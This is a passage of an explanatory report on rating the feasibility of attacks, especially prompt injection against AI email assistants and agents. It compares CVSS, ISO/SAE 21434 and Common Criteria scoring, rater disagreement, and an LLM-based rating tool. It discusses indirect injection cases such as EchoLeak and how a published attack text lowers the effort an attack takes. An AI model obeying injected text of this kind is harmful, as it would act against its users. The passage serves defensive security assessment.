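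### How far people agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each rate four of eight flaws from short written descriptions. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and close to 0 if the answers agree no more than random ones would.

| Flaw | Metric | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
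|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious web page opened in Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Malicious document opened in Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Interception of network traffic | Attack vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent | 0.75 |
| Script hidden in a link | User interaction | 76% required | 0.25 |
| Script stored on a web page | User interaction | 58% required | 0.02 |

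The interception flaw has a higher coefficient mainly because "network" and "adjacent" are neighbouring answers, so the formula treats the disagreement as smaller.

The stored script is the flaw most like an indirect prompt injection. An attacker leaves it on a web page, and it runs when the victim opens the page. Raters were almost evenly divided over whether opening the page counts as user interaction. The official CVSS examples count it, which suggests that a routine question to an email assistant should count too. But Microsoft and the NVD both chose "none" for user interaction in EchoLeak, and that choice alone can change the feasibility rating.

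These figures probably overstate how much raters usually disagree, because Wunder and colleagues chose flaws and metrics that experienced users had called contentious. However, they left out attack complexity, which they thought depended too much on context. Prompt injections also differ in attack complexity.

Raters were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell into a different severity class. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but consulting the official documentation while rating improved it. About 30 per cent of participants had never read the documentation. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get the low score that seemed right.

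Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people used an older version of CVSS. Their severity ratings differed from the official ones in 38 per cent of cases. The differences probably come mainly from the raters' inputs rather than the formula, since NIST (2022) found that the formula closely matches the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024) was meant to repeat the test on the version that AIVSS uses, but its results don't seem to be available.

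There is less evidence on whether raters agree about attack potential. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who reported from industry experience that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. The window of opportunity may be even harder to rate consistently for prompt injection, where the same mass mailing could get 0 points or 10.

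Small disagreements about individual factors can add up to a different feasibility rating. Suppose one analyst thinks an attack takes a proficient person up to a week, with public information, unlimited access and a laptop. Under ISO/SAE 21434 the total is 4, and feasibility is high. A second analyst who chooses the next level up for every factor gets 18, which is medium. But two analysts can also get totals of 0 and 13 and both report high feasibility, so a study of agreement should compare the level chosen for each factor as well as the final rating.

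Evaluators may also be scoring different attacks. The Common Criteria manual acknowledges that evaluators find some weaknesses by using their experience as they examine a product, and that this method isn't repeatable. Under the manual, evaluators should document what they found so that others can repeat the conclusions. For an AI agent, differences in which attacks evaluators find could matter more than disagreement about points, because one laboratory might take an afternoon to find an injection that works while another finds nothing in a month.

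### The same judgements under different methods

Analysts who agree on every factor can still report different ratings if they use different methods. Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the attack potential method by calculation, without human raters. They rated all 256 combinations of levels for the four factors the methods share, using their half-the-sum formula to fill in elapsed time. They report that the two methods gave the same rating in 189 cases. HEAVENS gave a higher feasibility rating in 55 cases and a lower one in 12, and the ratings never differed by more than one level.

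The tables in their paper don't seem to support such close agreement. For example, a layman with standard equipment who needs strictly confidential knowledge (11 points) and has difficult access (10 points) scores 21. Adding half of that for time gives 31.5, which is very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives 3 points for each of the two difficult factors, and the total of 6 is medium, two levels away. With the printed values, the attack potential method rates 150 of the 256 combinations as very low and HEAVENS rates at most 35 that low, so the methods can agree on no more than 141. The researchers may have used different values from those they printed.

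In the reported figures, the choice of method still changes about a quarter of the ratings. For example, the expert's three-week injection scores 14 for attack potential, which is medium feasibility. HEAVENS gives it 2 points for an expert and 1 for specialised equipment, and a total of 3 is rated high. A rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the method and gives the factor levels.

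### Language models as raters

Software could apply one method the same way every time. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes DefenseWeaver, a system that uses GPT-4 to carry out much of a TARA. In three separate roles, the model proposes ways to attack each component, joins them into a tree of attack paths, and scores every step on the five factors with a brief explanation of each score. To guide the scoring, the software retrieves similar steps from a library that began with about 5,000 expert ratings.

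DefenseWeaver then combines the steps. If several steps must all succeed, it uses the highest score for each factor, and if any one of them is enough, it uses the step with the lowest total. The first rule can underestimate time. Three one-month steps would score 4 points for time, although three months scores 17 under ISO/SAE 21434.

Seven security experts compared DefenseWeaver's attack trees with trees they had drawn themselves, judging five qualities. The reasonableness of the ratings was only part of one quality, logical rationality, on which DefenseWeaver's trees averaged 3.62 out of 4 and the experts' trees 3.43. The researchers also tested DefenseWeaver's output on components from four real cars and confirmed 11 attack paths.

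Neither check shows that the scores were accurate. The researchers considered testing only paths with at least medium feasibility, so they could have missed an easy attack that the model had wrongly rated as hard. A successful test shows that an attack works, but not whether it needed the expertise or time recorded in its score. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model's scores matched an expert's, or whether the model gave the same scores when it rated the same attack twice.

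Another risk of using a language model to rate prompt injections is that the attack text could influence the model. Yang and colleagues say they added defences against prompt injection but give no test results for them.

The main attraction is speed, since DefenseWeaver took about 26 seconds per case and an expert took 36 minutes. An organisation could therefore repeat its ratings often, but it would have to remove outdated examples from the library or the model might keep copying them.

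### When the standards require another look

Common Criteria requires some reassessment when a product is built from components that have already been evaluated. Evaluators of the combined product must search for weaknesses that have become public since the component evaluations. They normally don't need to reconsider older public weaknesses, but they must do so if the attack potential needed to exploit one has fallen significantly, for example because new technology has made the attack simpler.

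An agent built on a separately evaluated model would fit this rule well, and a published program that writes attack texts seems to be the kind of new technology it covers. In the example of the expert's search program, publication lowered the total from 14 to 3. But the manual doesn't define "significantly" in points, and the rule applies only when someone evaluates a combined product. It also doesn't require anyone to warn people who rely on an old rating.

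The EU certification scheme, by contrast, allows an unchanged product to be reassessed when new threats appear. According to Röttgermann and colleagues, ISO/SAE 21434 requires car manufacturers to keep analysing vulnerabilities throughout the product's life. Breier and Hou propose reopening a decision about a hardware attack when the design or the attackers under consideration change, when someone discovers another key or security decision that needs protection, or when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components.

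Publishing an attack can greatly increase its feasibility rating. The first attacker to use electromagnetic pulses against a chip's security check might need up to six months (17 points), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 27, which is very low feasibility. Someone who follows the published procedure needs about a week, so the total falls to 11 and feasibility becomes high.

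### Updating ratings from outside data

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) proposes adjusting the feasibility tables with data from social media and markets instead of waiting for an analyst to reopen a rating. The framework's software searches Twitter for terms related to a type of attack and ranks the results by views, interactions and popularity. It uses the ranking to change the standard's weights, but only for attacks that a vehicle's owner approves of, such as illegal engine tuning.

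In one example, the standard's attack-vector method rated physical reprogramming of an engine controller as having low feasibility, although such attacks were common. Data from Twitter raised the rating. When the researchers used only recent posts, the ranking changed again and favoured attacks through the car's diagnostic port. The result depends on how far back the researchers search.

They also estimate how much money an attacker could afford to spend. For excavators in Europe, they counted 1,406 potential customers for a device that disables the exhaust filter. At a profit of €310 per device, shared among three competing sellers, the calculation is:

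1,406 × €310 ÷ 3 ≈ €145,000

They conclude that the filter should withstand an attacker who invests that much. A similar estimate for prompt injection could show whether a criminal would pay for a long search, but it would measure motive as well as effort.

Popularity is a poor measure of feasibility when attacks are easy to copy. Google's scan of the web found few of the advanced data-theft texts that researchers had published, so someone rating by popularity might have judged those attacks difficult. Attackers could also distort the data with false posts, as Oberti and colleagues acknowledge. Public posts would be more useful for finding attack texts to test than for setting the points.

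### Targeted attack feasibility

A rating describes a product as it is, but a carmaker may also want to tell a supplier how resistant a component should be. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a planned companion to ISO/SAE 21434, introduces targeted attack feasibility for this purpose. It is the feasibility rating an attack should have once the supplier has added defences.

Wooderson's 2025 slides, *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, list November 2022 as the start of the project and early 2026 as the expected publication date. In October 2026, Breier and Hou still described the document as "under publication". Once published, it will be valid for three years and can be extended once for another three.

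The document also develops cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thoroughly a company should do its security work. Wooderson suggests, for example, that the second of the four levels should require an assessor from outside the development team, and the third an assessor from outside the department. Targeted attack feasibility instead concerns how strong the defences are, and a thorough process can still produce a weak filter.

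Suppose a carmaker orders a voice assistant with a target attack feasibility of "low or below" for prompt injection, which means every attack must score at least 20 points. If someone later publishes a new attack text, the assistant may no longer meet the target. A contract that specifies a target should therefore also specify who repeats the tests and when.

### A model update and a newly published attack text

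Suppose a company rated its email assistant in January, when the easiest known attack was the expert's three-week injection. In March the company switches the assistant to a new model. In April a stranger publishes an attack text that works on the updated assistant. The table uses CEM points.

| Factor | January | After the model update | After the text appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | Reopen: a new search may take more or less time | 0 |
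| Expertise | 6 | Reopen: an old text or a public program may now work | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | Keep at 0, since public information is still available | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | Reopen if the update changes alerts or limits on attempts | 0, if one message is enough |
| Equipment | 4 | Reopen: the search may need different tools | 0 |
| Total | 14 | Unknown until someone tests it | 0 |
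| Attack feasibility | Medium | Unknown until someone tests it | High |

The March update could raise or lower the rating, because attack texts can stop working on a new model or start working on it. Rerunning a collection of old attack texts is a first test that takes little effort. If one works, the company knows that feasibility is high. If all of them fail, it still has to repeat the search for new attack texts before it can restore the January rating.

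The company will know about the update if it chose the new model itself. If it uses a provider's model and the provider updates it without renaming it, the company may find out only by running the same tests on a schedule. A customer who relies on the January rating is even less likely to know about the change.

Anyone can read the text published in April, but somebody has to realise that it affects this assistant. The author may have written it for another agent, and texts that work on a resistant model often work on weaker ones. The company therefore needs to collect new texts and try them on its assistant, even when they name a different product. If attackers share a text privately, the company may not learn of it until it finds a successful attack.

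A high feasibility rating based on an attack that an evaluator has carried out stays valid until something blocks that attack. If the attack scored 3, that version of the product can be attacked with that much effort, and later discoveries can only show that it takes less. A low rating depends on nobody having found an easier attack, so a single new injection text can overturn it.

The January rating shows only that the company's evaluators, with the time and tools they had, found no attack scoring below 14 on that version. By April, an attack may no longer take an expert three weeks.
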